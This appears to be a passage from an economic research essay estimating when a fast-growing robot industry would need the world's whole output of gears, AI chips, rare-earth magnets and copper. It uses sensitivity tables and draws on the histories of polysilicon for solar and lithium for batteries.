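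The dates also depend on how much of each input a robot needs. The early reducer date assumes complex hands that triple the number of gears. The chip dates cover Carlsmith's whole range of estimates for the brain's computing power, and the magnet dates cover 2 to 4.5 kilograms per robot. Copper ranges from 39 kilograms per robot, if factories and data centers need no grid, to 570 kilograms, if each robot uses five H100s. The early copper date therefore depends on the number of chips assumed per robot.

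The supply growth rates come from what producers plan or have managed before. Reducer makers' current plans would quadruple output in five years. For chips, the late date uses the 43% growth that analysts expect in packaging capacity in 2026. World output of rare earths, which include the NdPr used in magnets, rose from 64,500 tonnes in 1994 to 390,000 in 2025, about 6% a year, according to the US Geological Survey. Lithium output grew about 13% a year over the same period, from 6,100 tonnes (not counting the United States) to 290,000, as lithium-ion batteries spread. The magnet date would move from 12.5 years to 13.7 if NdPr output grew as fast as rare earth output has, and to 15.3 if it grew as fast as lithium output has.

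Copper output has less room to grow. S&P Global expects mine output to fall from 23 million tonnes to 22 million by 2040 if companies open no new mines, which would bring the copper date forward by about three weeks. Mines would have to produce at least 32 million tonnes a year to close the gap between supply and demand, and growth to that level would delay the date by only five months.

Solar power gives some idea of how large a share of an input one fast-growing industry can get. ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), an annual survey of solar manufacturers, equipment makers and researchers, estimates that solar cells took 21.4% of the world's silver supply in 2025. It also cites a silver-industry estimate of 17%. If robot makers could get only 17% to 21.4% of an input, they would run short of it 2.2 to 2.6 years before the crossing date in the reference case.

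The starting size ranges from the 7,000 humanoids that the International Federation of Robotics counted for 2025 to a broader count that adds Denain and Rivière's 81,000 quadrupeds. Each quadruped counts as a third of a humanoid, except for reducers, which are calculated from the quadrupeds' own gear counts. Starting from 2026 shipments, which fall inside this range, would bring every date forward by about nine months. Adding the 570,000 robotic arms built in 2025, each counted as a whole humanoid, would bring the chip, magnet and copper dates forward by 5.2 years. But that assumes arm production also starts doubling every year, and it has been doubling every eight years.

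### Which assumptions matter most

For magnets, changing the doubling time from 6 to 16 months moves the date by 10.4 years. The available share moves it by 3.3 years, supply growth by 2.7, the starting size by 2.6 and the magnet mass per robot by 1.2. The doubling time also has the largest effect for copper, moving the date by 11.6 years, compared with 3.9 for copper per robot and less than one for supply growth.

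Reducers have a small supply ratio, so the doubling time affects their date less. Changing it moves the date by 4.1 years, while changing any one of supply growth, available share or starting size moves it by 3.3 years. Better figures for reducer makers' plans would therefore improve the date almost as much as a better forecast of robot growth.

For chips, varying the computing per robot moves the date by 13.3 years, supply growth by at least 11.5 years, and the doubling time by 9.0 years. Extending the range of doubling times to three years would raise that last effect to 27 years, the largest of the three figures. But the effect of supply growth has no upper limit, because if supply kept growing at the recent 2.5-fold pace, the robot industry would never need all the chips.

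The uncertainty about computing could be even larger. Binder, writing online as djbinder, discussed a requirement a thousand times higher. Each robot would then need 500 H100s, and the world's 2025 chip output would be enough for only 28,000 robots. Humanoid makers shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Those robots use far less computing, but they also can't do most manual work.

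Several errors in the same direction add up. With production doubling every year, the shortage would come after 7.3 years instead of 12.5 if each robot used 4.5 kilograms of magnet, robot makers could get only a tenth of the NdPr, and quadrupeds counted towards the starting size. It would come after 17.6 years if each robot used 2 kilograms, makers started from 7,000 humanoids and could buy the whole supply, and that supply grew as fast as lithium output has. Even with all these changes combined, the two dates are only about as far apart as the dates for doubling times of 6 and 16 months.

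The doubling time is also the hardest assumption to improve by studying parts and materials, because it depends partly on how much people choose to save. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates how long electricity output takes to double if plants run around the clock and construction has no delays. The answer is 2.4 years if people hold consumption at today's level and invest the rest, 3.8 years at roughly today's savings rate, and almost six years if people consume 80% of national income. Binder declines to predict the savings rate, which an arms race could raise and attractive new consumer goods could lower.

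### If growth speeds up

The doubling time may not be constant. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if engineers made robots twice as easy to build, the same factories could turn out twice as many and the growth rate would double. To estimate how soon this might happen, they collected studies of how many times an industry must double its production to halve its costs. Hardware took 1 to 2.5 doublings, energy technologies 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole 3. Computer chips, which they call an outlier, took only 0.2 during the long-running improvement known as Moore's law. Their only estimate for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data.

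ITRPV finds that solar module prices have dropped 26% with each doubling of total shipments since 1976. At that rate the price halves every 2.3 doublings, which is within the range of 1 to 5.

Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of production, starting from a doubling time of one year. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each. Five doublings then take 4.0 years, 12 take 5.6 and 18 take 5.9. The series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to 6, so in theory production becomes infinite after six years, though something would obviously stop it first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. If robots could never double faster than rats, 18 doublings would take 6.3 years,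 so this limit makes little difference to the dates.

| Growth rate doubles after every | Reducers | AI chips | NdPr | Copper (96 kg) | Copper (robot only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.0 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 17.5 |
| 10 doublings | 5.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| 5 doublings | 5.0 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 doublings | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 1 doubling | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

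(Years after 2025, with a first doubling time of one year and world output fixed.)

If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, all the dates fall between 4.0 and 5.9 years, and the amount of each input in a robot hardly matters. Doubling the copper per robot would bring the copper date forward by three weeks, compared with a year at a constant growth rate. Carlsmith's 10,000-fold range for computing would put the chip date between 3.6 and 5.9 years, compared with 4.1 to 17.4 at a constant rate. Every date is still proportional to the first doubling time, so if the first doubling took two years, every date in the table would be twice as far away.

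The table also starts the speed-up in 2025, which is too early, because Davidson and Hadshar's argument is about robots that build robots. If production doubled every year until 2030, and only then did the growth rate start to double every three doublings, robots would need all the chips after 9.4 years, the NdPr after 9.9 and the copper after 10.2. The reducer date would stay at 5.0 years, and the later dates would still fall within a year of each other.

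Solar power is evidence that costs can fall this quickly, but not that falling costs make growth speed up. Makers shipped 703 gigawatts of modules in 2024 and 706 in 2025, although a module cost far less than a decade earlier. Davidson and Hadshar could fairly reply that solar panels don't build solar panels, so their growth depends on customers, whereas cheaper robots would directly speed up robot production. But that distinction means experience curves alone can't show that growth would accelerate.

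Acceleration also requires suppliers to solve each shortage almost immediately. In the three-doublings case, the sector would need the world's whole output of reducers a year and a half before it needed all the chips. A chip factory can take longer than that to build, and recent mines took about 18 years to open. The last few doublings in the table would therefore need supplies from factories and mines that nobody had started to build when reducers ran short.

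### Using less of each input

Engineers can delay a shortage by putting less of the scarce input into each robot. If the amount per robot falls at a continuous rate h, the crossing date is the same as if world output grew at s + h instead of its actual rate, s. Cutting the copper in each robot at a continuous rate of 5% a year therefore delays the crossing date as much as adding 5 percentage points to the annual growth rate of copper mining.

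Solar cells are a good test of how fast an industry can cut its use of a scarce material, because they use silver to carry current out of the cell and silver is expensive. Hallam, Kim and colleagues (2023) calculated in *The silver learning curve for photovoltaics and projected silver demand* that silver use per watt has fallen by about 20.3% with each doubling of the industry's cumulative output. Cumulative shipments rose 29% in 2025, about a third of a doubling, so at that pace silver use per watt falls about 8% a year.

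ITRPV's forecasts are for newer cell designs. It expects silver in TOPCon cells, now the most common type, to fall from 10 milligrams per watt to 6.3 within ten years, close to the 6.8 that the learning curve would predict if shipments stayed flat. For heterojunction cells, a rival design, ITRPV expects a fall from 12.0 to 4.3. The next table applies these savings to the NdPr in robots.

| Material saved | Saving per year (continuous) | NdPr date, robots doubling yearly | NdPr date, doubling every 3 years |
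|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.5 | 38 |
| Silicon per solar wafer, forecast | 3.0% | 13.1 | 43 |
| Silver per watt, TOPCon, forecast | 4.6% | 13.4 | 47 |
| Silver per watt, learning curve at 2025 growth | 8.2% | 14.2 | 58 |
| Silver per watt, heterojunction, forecast | 10.3% | 14.7 | 68 |

If robot production doubles every year, even the fastest of these savings delays the date by only about two years. Manufacturers can cut their use of a material faster for a short time. Mercom India's *Silver Demand Forecast to Drop 19% in 2026* (2026) reports that solar manufacturers will use 151 million ounces of silver this year as they cut the amount per cell and replace some of it with copper. The price of silver had more than doubled in the twelve months to June 2026. If robot makers could cut the NdPr in each robot by 19% every year, they would need the world's whole output after 18 years instead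 of 12.5, but solar makers have not kept up such a pace for long.

Robot makers have less reason to save metal than solar-cell makers do. At June 2026 prices, the silver in a solar cell cost about 2.5 cents per watt, while a finished module sold for about 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025. The magnet metals and the copper in a $30,000 robot each cost only about 0.3% of its price. Prices would have to rise a great deal before robot makers had as strong a reason to save these metals as cell makers have to save silver. Savings have also been slower outside solar. Japan's rare-earth demand has fallen by an average of only a little over 2% a year since 2010.

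Material savings are also uneven. In pv magazine's *The richest silver mine isn’t underground but in solar*, Pablo Ribeiro Dias, who co-wrote the silver study and now works for a solar recycling company, says silver per watt falls for years, jumps when manufacturers adopt a new cell design, and then falls again. ITRPV's figures for 2025 are 8.9 milligrams per watt for the older PERC cells and 10.5 for the TOPCon cells that replaced them. Robots may follow the same pattern. Changing from simple grippers to hands with dozens of small joints could triple the number of gears per robot just as production starts to grow quickly.

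A sudden drop in material use can also delay the date. Researchers at Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar institute, made pilot TOPCon solar cells with 1.1 milligrams of silver per watt by plating them with nickel, copper and a little silver (*Silver Consumption in TOPCon Solar Cells Reduced by Factor 10*). The cells turned 24% of sunlight into electricity. For a sector that doubles every year, a tenfold cut in one step allows 3.3 more doublings, which is more than a decade of saving 10% a year would allow. Switching robots from neodymium to another magnet material would work in the same way.

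Copper use is harder to cut. S&P Global says that many users have already cut copper where they could, and that aluminium conducts only 60% as well, so aluminium cables take up more of the limited space inside data centers. Optical fibre can replace some cables between racks, saving 4 to 5 kilograms of copper per kilowatt. For a robot that uses half an H100, this would save about 3 of the 96 kilograms of copper and delay the copper date by about two and a half weeks.

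If savings come from experience in making robots, they come faster when production grows faster. Suppose the input per robot fell by 20.3% with every doubling of robot production, as silver per watt has with every doubling of solar output. Each doubling would then raise demand by a factor of only 1.6, and the sector would need about 50% more doublings to reach world output. If production doubled every year, the sector would need the world's whole output of reducers after 7.4 years instead of 5.0, and of NdPr after 18.6 years instead of 12.5. After 18.6 years, each robot would contain only 14 grams of NdPr, 1.5% of the present amount. Engineers would probably run out of ways to use less well before that unless they replaced the magnets altogether.

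### When the sector never needs the whole supply

If s and h add up to at least the growth rate of robot production, robot demand never reaches world output. The next table shows how fast supply would have to grow each year to prevent that if robot makers kept using the same amount of each input per robot.

| Doubling time of robot production | Supply growth needed (a year) | Inputs that have grown this fast, or that producers plan to expand this fast |
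|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | None |
| 1 year | 2-fold | AI chips since 2024; strain wave gears at the Chinese maker Laifual |
| 16 months | 68% | The same |
| 3 years | 26% | Also reducers in general, under current plans |

If chip output grew 43% a year and robots doubled every year, robots would never need all the chips as long as the computing per robot fell by about 29% a year. This is quite possible, because Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. If robot developers used all of that gain to run the same software on fewer chips, robots could keep doubling every year without ever needing the world's whole chip output, even if that output stayed fixed. But developers may run larger models instead, and then the computing per robot could stay the same or rise.

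If robot production doubles every year, the supply of magnets and copper doesn't come close to keeping up. If it doubled every three years, NdPr output grew as fast as lithium output has, and robot makers cut the NdPr in each robot at the rate of the silver learning curve, robots would need the whole NdPr output in about 360 years, which is effectively never. For copper, 4.2% yearly supply growth and the 4.6% yearly saving forecast for TOPCon cells would be enough only if robot production doubled every eight years or more slowly. Production of robotic arms has doubled about every eight years. This also assumes that robot makers get their share of the new copper, and S&P Global expects demand from other users to grow faster than supply.

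If robot growth accelerates, the sector does come to need the whole output in nearly all of these cases, because a growth rate that keeps doubling eventually exceeds any constant s + h. If chip output grew 2.5-fold a year and the sector's growth rate doubled each time the sector had doubled three times, the sector would need all the chips after 5.9 years, compared with 5.5 years if chip output were fixed.

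## Does growth stop once the sector needs the whole supply?

Growth slows sharply but doesn't stop. If robot makers can't replace an input, then once they need its whole supply, their production can grow only as fast as suppliers expand and engineers cut the amount in each robot. Solar-cell and battery makers have both outgrown the supply of a key material in the past 25 years, and both kept growing while the price of that material rose severalfold. But their suppliers could expand within a few years, while copper and rare-earth mines take 16 years or more to open.

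### Growth after the crossing

After the crossing date, robot production can't exceed the robot ceiling, which rises at the rate supply grows plus the rate intensity falls. If supply grows 3% a year and intensity falls 10% a year, production grows 13% a year. It then doubles every 5.3 years (0.693 ÷ 0.13) instead of every year.

The next table applies this to the four inputs. The supply rates are reducer makers' current plans, the expected growth of chip packaging, the long-run growth of rare-earth output and last year's growth in copper mining. The savings rates for NdPr and copper are two of the rates for silver in solar cells.

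| Input | Supply growth (continuous, a year) | Savings per robot (a year) | Doubling time after the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers | 27.7% | none | 2.5 years |
| AI chips | 35.8% | none | 1.9 years |
| NdPr | 5.8% | 8.2% | 5.0 years |
| Copper | 1.0% | 4.6% | 12 years |

A shortage of one input also delays shortages of the others. Suppose reducer output keeps doubling every 2.5 years. Robot makers would need all of it after 8.3 years, and from then on their output could grow no faster than reducer output. They would need all the world's NdPr after 18.9 years instead of 12.5, and all its copper after about 22 years instead of 13.9, which would give miners six to eight more years to prepare.

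The number of robots in use would keep rising for years after yearly production stopped growing. In a sector that has been doubling production every year and scraps 10% of its robots annually, the robots in use equal about 1.3 years of production. If production then stayed flat, the number in use would double in 1.6 years and double again in another 4.1. It would level off at ten years of production, nearly eight times the number at the crossing date.

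Slower growth also reduces the need for new factories, so each robot takes less material in total. In the earlier example of a robot industry and a machine industry, each robot took 50 kilograms of copper in total when production doubled every year. At 13% growth it would take about 14 kilograms, so the same copper could make 3.7 times as many robots. This gain of almost two doublings would happen only once, as the sector's growth slowed.

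### When the input can be replaced

If designers can replace the input completely, the limit disappears and the sector pays only the extra cost of the replacement. For example, the single-product economy used to explain the Von Neumann rate doubles in about 13.5 months. If a replacement material made all the plant 10% more expensive, the economy would double in 15 months. If it made the plant 50% more expensive, doubling would take 22 months, still much less than 5.3 years.

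Most replacements cover only some uses, so they delay the crossing without removing it. Aluminium is the main alternative to copper. Binder notes that aluminium cable, though thicker, weighs half as much as copper cable for the same current, and that most overhead power lines already use it. Up to 57 of the 96 kilograms of copper needed for each robot are in the grid. If aluminium replaced all 57 kilograms, the crossing would come after 15.2 years instead of 13.9.

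The world would have enough electricity to make the aluminium. At 240 million robots a year, the grid would need about 7 million tonnes of aluminium. Smelting that much would take roughly 100 terawatt-hours, or 0.3% of the electricity the world now generates. The remaining 39 kilograms of copper per robot are harder to replace, because most of that copper is in data centers, where space is tight.

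### Prices rise before the crossing

Prices start to rise before the crossing date, and how long before depends on how strongly suppliers and other buyers respond to price changes. *Energy Transition Metals* (Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer, 2022) estimates the supply elasticity, the percentage change in output for each 1% change in price, for four metals.

Data on price and output alone aren't enough to estimate the elasticity, because both change for several reasons. A strike raises the price while output falls, and a worldwide boom raises the prices of all metals at once. Boer and his two co-authors, economists at the International Monetary Fund, built a statistical model of yearly world economic activity, metal output and metal prices, with data going back to 1879 for copper and 1955 for lithium. They used the model, along with known episodes such as the rise in battery demand in 2017, to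 separate surges in demand for a single metal from booms and supply disruptions. The table gives the percentage by which a metal's output rises when a surge in demand for it raises its price by 10%.

| Metal | Same year | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Cobalt | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Nickel | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Lithium | 12.5% | 20.1% |

The estimates are rough. In an earlier version of the paper, Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2021) put lithium's same-year response at 16.9%. They attribute the difference between metals mainly to how companies extract them. Copper, nickel and cobalt come from mines that take 16 years on average to go from exploration to construction. Companies extract much of the world's lithium from salty underground water, and new sites take up to seven years.

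Suppose buyers outside the robot industry cut their purchases by 2% when the price rises 10%. This is an assumption, though Boer and colleagues also describe demand for metals as inelastic. The next table compares an input whose production can't rise with one whose production responds to price as copper's does within the same year.

| Robot makers' purchases (share of today's output) | Years before the crossing date, if production doubles yearly | Price if output is fixed | Price if output responds like copper | Other buyers' purchases, if output responds |
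|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 1.3 times today's | 1.1 times | 98% of today's |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 97% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 4.2 times | 1.5 times | 92% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 32 times | 2.1 times | 86% |
| 100% | 0 | no price is high enough | 4.1 times | 75% |

The actual outcome would probably lie between the two price columns. In the last row, copper output would have to rise by about 75% within a year. American mines run at about 85% of capacity, according to Federal Reserve data that Binder uses, so running them at full capacity would raise their output by only about 18%.

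Robot makers could pay these prices. The copper behind one robot now costs about $960, compared with roughly $65,000 of equipment. If the 20-year elasticity held for very large changes, raising copper output eightfold would require a price about 11 times today's, and each robot's copper would cost nearly $11,000. Time is the harder problem, because in the reference case the sector would need that much copper only three years after the crossing date, while the elasticity describes how much miners expand output over 20 years.

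Boer and colleagues modeled a scenario in which the world reaches net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 and lithium use rises more than twentyfold by 2040. In their model, lithium prices rose several hundred percent. A twentyfold rise over 20 years means doubling about every 4.6 years. Robot makers who doubled production every year would go from using 5% of world copper output to using all of it, also a twentyfold rise, in 4.3 years.

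### Solar cells and polysilicon

Most solar cells are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that the chip industry also uses. Until the early 2000s, chipmakers were the main customers and steadily bought 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, according to pv magazine's *What’s next for polysilicon?*. Solar companies were small enough to meet their needs with chipmakers' scrap.

Germany raised its subsidies for solar power in 2004. Demand for panels jumped, and a polysilicon shortage began that April. When polysilicon plants were already running at full capacity, solar used about a third of world output, according to the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor. Solar's share passed one-half in 2006, according to Earth Policy Institute's *Solar Cell Production Jumps 50 Percent in 2007*. So the shortage began when solar's demand still had to more than double to equal the whole supply.

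Polysilicon prices rose much as they do in the table's fixed-output column. The contract price rose from $40 a kilogram in 2004 to more than $200 by 2008, according to pv magazine. The spot price, which buyers without a contract pay, reached $475 in April 2008 (Bernreuter 2024, *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market*). Chipmakers gave up hardly any polysilicon, because silicon is a tiny part of what a chip costs. Solar companies had to rely on scrap, new supply and whatever polysilicon the chipmakers left.

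Yet solar production kept growing. The figures up to 2006 come from *World Annual Photovoltaic Production, 1975-2007* (2008), a table by the Earth Policy Institute, an American environmental research group. The 2007 figure comes from Jäger-Waldau's *PV Status Report* (2008), a European Commission survey. The 2008 figure comes from the following year's survey, as reported in PV Tech's *Massive PV production capacity increase underway, says EU’s Joint Research Centre*.

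| Year | Solar cells made (megawatts) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 748 | |
| 2004 | 1,194 | 59% |
| 2005 | 1,786 | 50% |
| 2006 | 2,521 | 41% |
| 2007 | about 4,000 | about 60% |
| 2008 | about 7,300 | about 80% |

Growth slowed for two years, with the doubling time lengthening from 1.5 to 2.0 years, then sped up while silicon was at its most expensive. But the 2008 figure may be too high. If a tenth of those cells used no silicon wafers and the rest needed 8 grams of silicon per watt, they would have taken about 53,000 tonnes. Solar Power Management's *SEMI See Polysilicon Growth* puts world shipments to all users that year at only 43,901 tonnes, though that count may leave out some new producers.

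Growth would probably have been faster without the shortage, though the totals don't show this. Sharp, the largest solar cell maker for over six years, expected to grow only 4% in 2007 because it couldn't get enough polysilicon, while the industry grew by at least 50%. Cell and module makers left about a quarter of their capacity idle that year. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reports that the shortage halted a steady 40-year fall in panel prices. German subsidies also protected demand by guaranteeing panel owners a fixed price for their electricity, which helped them afford expensive panels.

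Replacing polysilicon accounted for only about a ninth of the solar industry's growth from 2003 to 2007. Thin-film cells, which use little or no polysilicon, grew from about 33 megawatts to 400 over those years, according to Earth Policy Institute and Jäger-Waldau. Most of the rest of the growth came from new silicon, scrap and thinner wafers. Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market* finds that each gigawatt of solar capacity in 2023 needed a quarter of the silicon it needed in 2006, a fall of about 8% a year.

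New supply came late because neither polysilicon makers nor solar companies wanted to pay for it in advance. The polysilicon makers had lost money on earlier expansions for the chip industry and wanted firm commitments. Because spot prices were low, solar companies didn't want to make large prepayments. A new plant can take three years to build and bring to full production, so the shortage lasted until plants ordered after prices rose began to deliver. The number of plants grew from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010, and by 2010 the spot price had fallen to $55. More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013.

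The price of polysilicon took about four years to peak, and supply took about six to catch up. In that time solar production doubled three or four times. Robot production that doubled yearly would grow 16-fold in four years and 64-fold in six, so the same delay would leave a much larger gap between supply and demand. The solar case is a reasonable guide for gears but not for mines, since polysilicon makers needed only factories and their raw material, quartz, was abundant.

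### Batteries and lithium

Lithium does come from mines and wells, but these can be developed quickly. World output was about 32,500 tonnes in 2015, based on the national shares in the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026). In 2025 it was 290,000 tonnes, excluding the United States, according to the US Geological Survey's yearly summary, *Lithium* (Jaskula 2026). Output grew about 24% a year over that decade, almost twice its average rate since 1994.

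Batteries now use about 231,000 tonnes of lithium, or 88% of the world's total, by Jaskula's figures. That is seven times what the world mined in 2015. If lithium output had stayed at its 2015 level, the battery industry would have needed all of it years ago.

Buyers outside the battery industry, such as glass and grease makers, used about 32,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, nearly as much as the world produced in 2015. So they can't have cut their purchases much over that decade, and new supply must have met almost all the growth in battery demand. If these buyers used two-thirds as much in 2015 as in 2025, batteries took about a third of the lithium sold in 2015, and the amount used in batteries has doubled every 2.3 years since.

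Lithium prices surged twice. In 2017 they more than doubled, and producers raised output by over 80% the same year, according to the 2021 version of the Boer paper. In the second, larger surge, the average price of a tonne of battery-grade lithium carbonate rose from $11,700 in 2021 to $63,700 in 2022, then fell to $39,000 in 2023 and $11,800 in 2024, according to Jaskula. Supply therefore took about two years to bring the price back down. Output rose another 31% in 2025, partly because companies had invested while prices were high, and the average price fell to $9,000.

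Electric car sales doubled about every 1.7 years between 2014 and 2024, a period that included both surges in the price of lithium. If a typical car battery takes 50 kilograms of lithium carbonate, the price rise from 2021 to 2022 added about $2,600 to the battery's cost, which carmakers and buyers could absorb. World lithium consumption rose by only 20% in 2025, a rate at which it would double in nearly four years, but lithium was cheap that year, so a shortage can't explain the slower growth.

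If miners could expand NdPr output by 24% a year, as they did with lithium after 2015, robot makers in the reference case would need all of it after 18 years instead of 12.5. If robot production doubled every three years instead, that supply growth alone would almost keep pace. The lithium example shows that mining can grow fast enough for a moderately fast robot boom, but not that it can double every year for long.

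### How reserve forecasts have fared

*The Limits to Growth* projected in 1972 that known copper deposits would run out in the early 1990s, which implies growth in use of about 4.6% a year. Mining has grown only about 1.9% a year since then. Even at that slower rate, the reserves known in 1972 would have run out by about 2000.

Miners avoided this by adding to the reserves. Even at the 1972 rate, they would by now have mined about one and a half times the 1972 reserves, yet today's reserves are three times as large as they were then. Reserves grow because companies explore only as far ahead as they need to, and because better methods and higher prices turn poor rock into ore worth mining.

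Estimates of lithium reserves have also risen. Binder used a figure of 30 million tonnes from the US Geological Survey's 2025 edition, and Jaskula's 2026 edition gives 37 million. The increase came from updated company and government reports and equals 24 years of current production.

Forecasts of shortages in yearly output have a better record in the solar case. A 1999 study for the European Commission concluded that solar companies would run short of silicon towards 2005, according to Bernreuter Research, and the shortage came in 2004. Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament, gave a similar warning in 2000. Later forecasts were too pessimistic about supply. Dave Keck, an executive at a silicon manufacturer, told Silicon Semiconductor that there wasn't enough polysilicon to support solar's growth after 2008. New capacity arrived throughout 2008, and within two years there was a glut.

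One case can't establish a rule, and false warnings are easier to forget than correct ones. Still, the difference between reserves and yearly output makes sense. Companies can add to reserves by looking for more ore decades before they need it. Yearly output grows only when someone finishes a new plant or mine, so a forecast a few years ahead can count what companies are already building.

### Binder's case that minerals barely slow growth

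Binder estimates how much harder mining would become if the economy were 2, 5 or 10 times its present size. He assumes that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade, because a mine has to move and crush twice as much rock if the ore is half as rich. This matters most for copper. The ore that miners work has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today.

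| Size of the economy | Copper content of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

For copper, nickel, lead and zinc, he expects mining to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings of the economy. Iron needs about 1.5 times as much, and aluminium ore is practically unlimited. Because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain behind investment, he finds that these increases lower the economy's maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about eight days. He considers this an overestimate because it leaves out savings and replacements such as aluminium for copper.

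The copper calculation becomes doubtful in the last row. Below about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains that a mill can float out of crushed rock. It sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that a smooth extrapolation probably fails below that grade.

There may also be too little copper in the ground. Binder assumes that nearly all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use. An economy ten times as large would then need over 7 billion more tonnes, but he estimates that all deposits, including undiscovered ones, hold 5 to 6 billion. If only 450 million tonnes are in use, as S&P Global estimates, the economy would need about 4 billion more, and the deposits would be large enough. Either way, it would probably have to switch much of its wiring to aluminium, which Binder expects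 to happen once copper becomes expensive enough.

Oil is Binder's exception, because people burn it. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can still recover about 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned during construction. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which the remaining oil can't supply with current technology. Natural gas would last until the economy was 8 to 10 times its present size, and coal much longer. A commenter on his post pointed out that chemical plants can turn gas and coal into liquid fuel, though the capacity to do so would need to expand enormously.

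Binder therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Such an economy needs about 1.4 times as much electricity as today's, and more expensive power stations. It grows significantly more slowly than one that burns fossil fuels, but the gap narrows as solar panels and batteries get cheaper. This is a larger problem for the robot sector than the supply of any metal.

### Which assumption fits when

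Binder's result assumes that investors build mines in step with everything else, while the crossing dates assume that no new mines open at all.

His model includes construction delays. It raises the cost of each building by the growth that investors forgo while their money is tied up in an unfinished project, and it assumes an average wait of six months. This approach fits mines badly. If miners needed 16 years to respond and demand doubled every year, they would have to start building mines today with about 65,000 times the present output to keep up.

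But most of those 16 years go into exploration, permits and financing, when little money is tied up. Suppose robots and AI reduced the whole process to three years of construction, with an average wait of 18 months. At a growth rate of 0.79, Binder's method would then treat each mine as about 3.3 times as expensive. That is close to the largest increase he expects from poorer ore, so the growth rate would again fall by a few hundredths at most. Whether minerals matter therefore depends mainly on how much of the 16 years people can cut. AI could plausibly speed up exploration and engineering, but governments decide how long permits take.

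The next table estimates when new supply would arrive if companies began to expand once robot makers were buying 5% of world output. If robot production doubles every year, that point comes 4.3 years before the crossing date.

| Input | Time to bring in new supply | Arrival relative to the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Precision gears | about 1 year | 3 years before |
| AI chips, if a factory takes 3 years | 3 years | 1 year before |
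| Lithium, for comparison | up to 7 years | up to 3 years after |
| Copper and rare earths | 16 to 18 years | 12 to 14 years after |

Suppliers may well wait longer than this. Polysilicon makers were still hesitating when solar companies were buying about a third of their output. A supplier that waited until robot makers took a similar share would start building only 1.6 years before the crossing date, so a factory that takes three years to build would open more than a year late.

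For copper and rare earths, fixed output is the better assumption until well after the crossing date. A company that began exploring for copper today would finish its mine in about 2042, three years after the robot industry needs all the copper in the reference case. For gears, the assumption holds for only a year or two, so their early crossing date is the easiest to postpone. Chips fall in between, and how long the assumption holds for them depends on how fast chipmakers can expand, which is disputed.

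Binder's assumption fits later years, once robots staff the mines and the companies that build mines, and new mines take months or a few years to open.

Between those two periods, growth would probably come in bursts. If copper mining expanded eightfold, the sector could double yearly for three more years before it again needed everything the mines produced. Solar companies went through a milder version of this. Polysilicon was scarce from 2004, plentiful from 2010 and scarce again after 2020, when demand recovered faster than producers could replace the plants they had closed.
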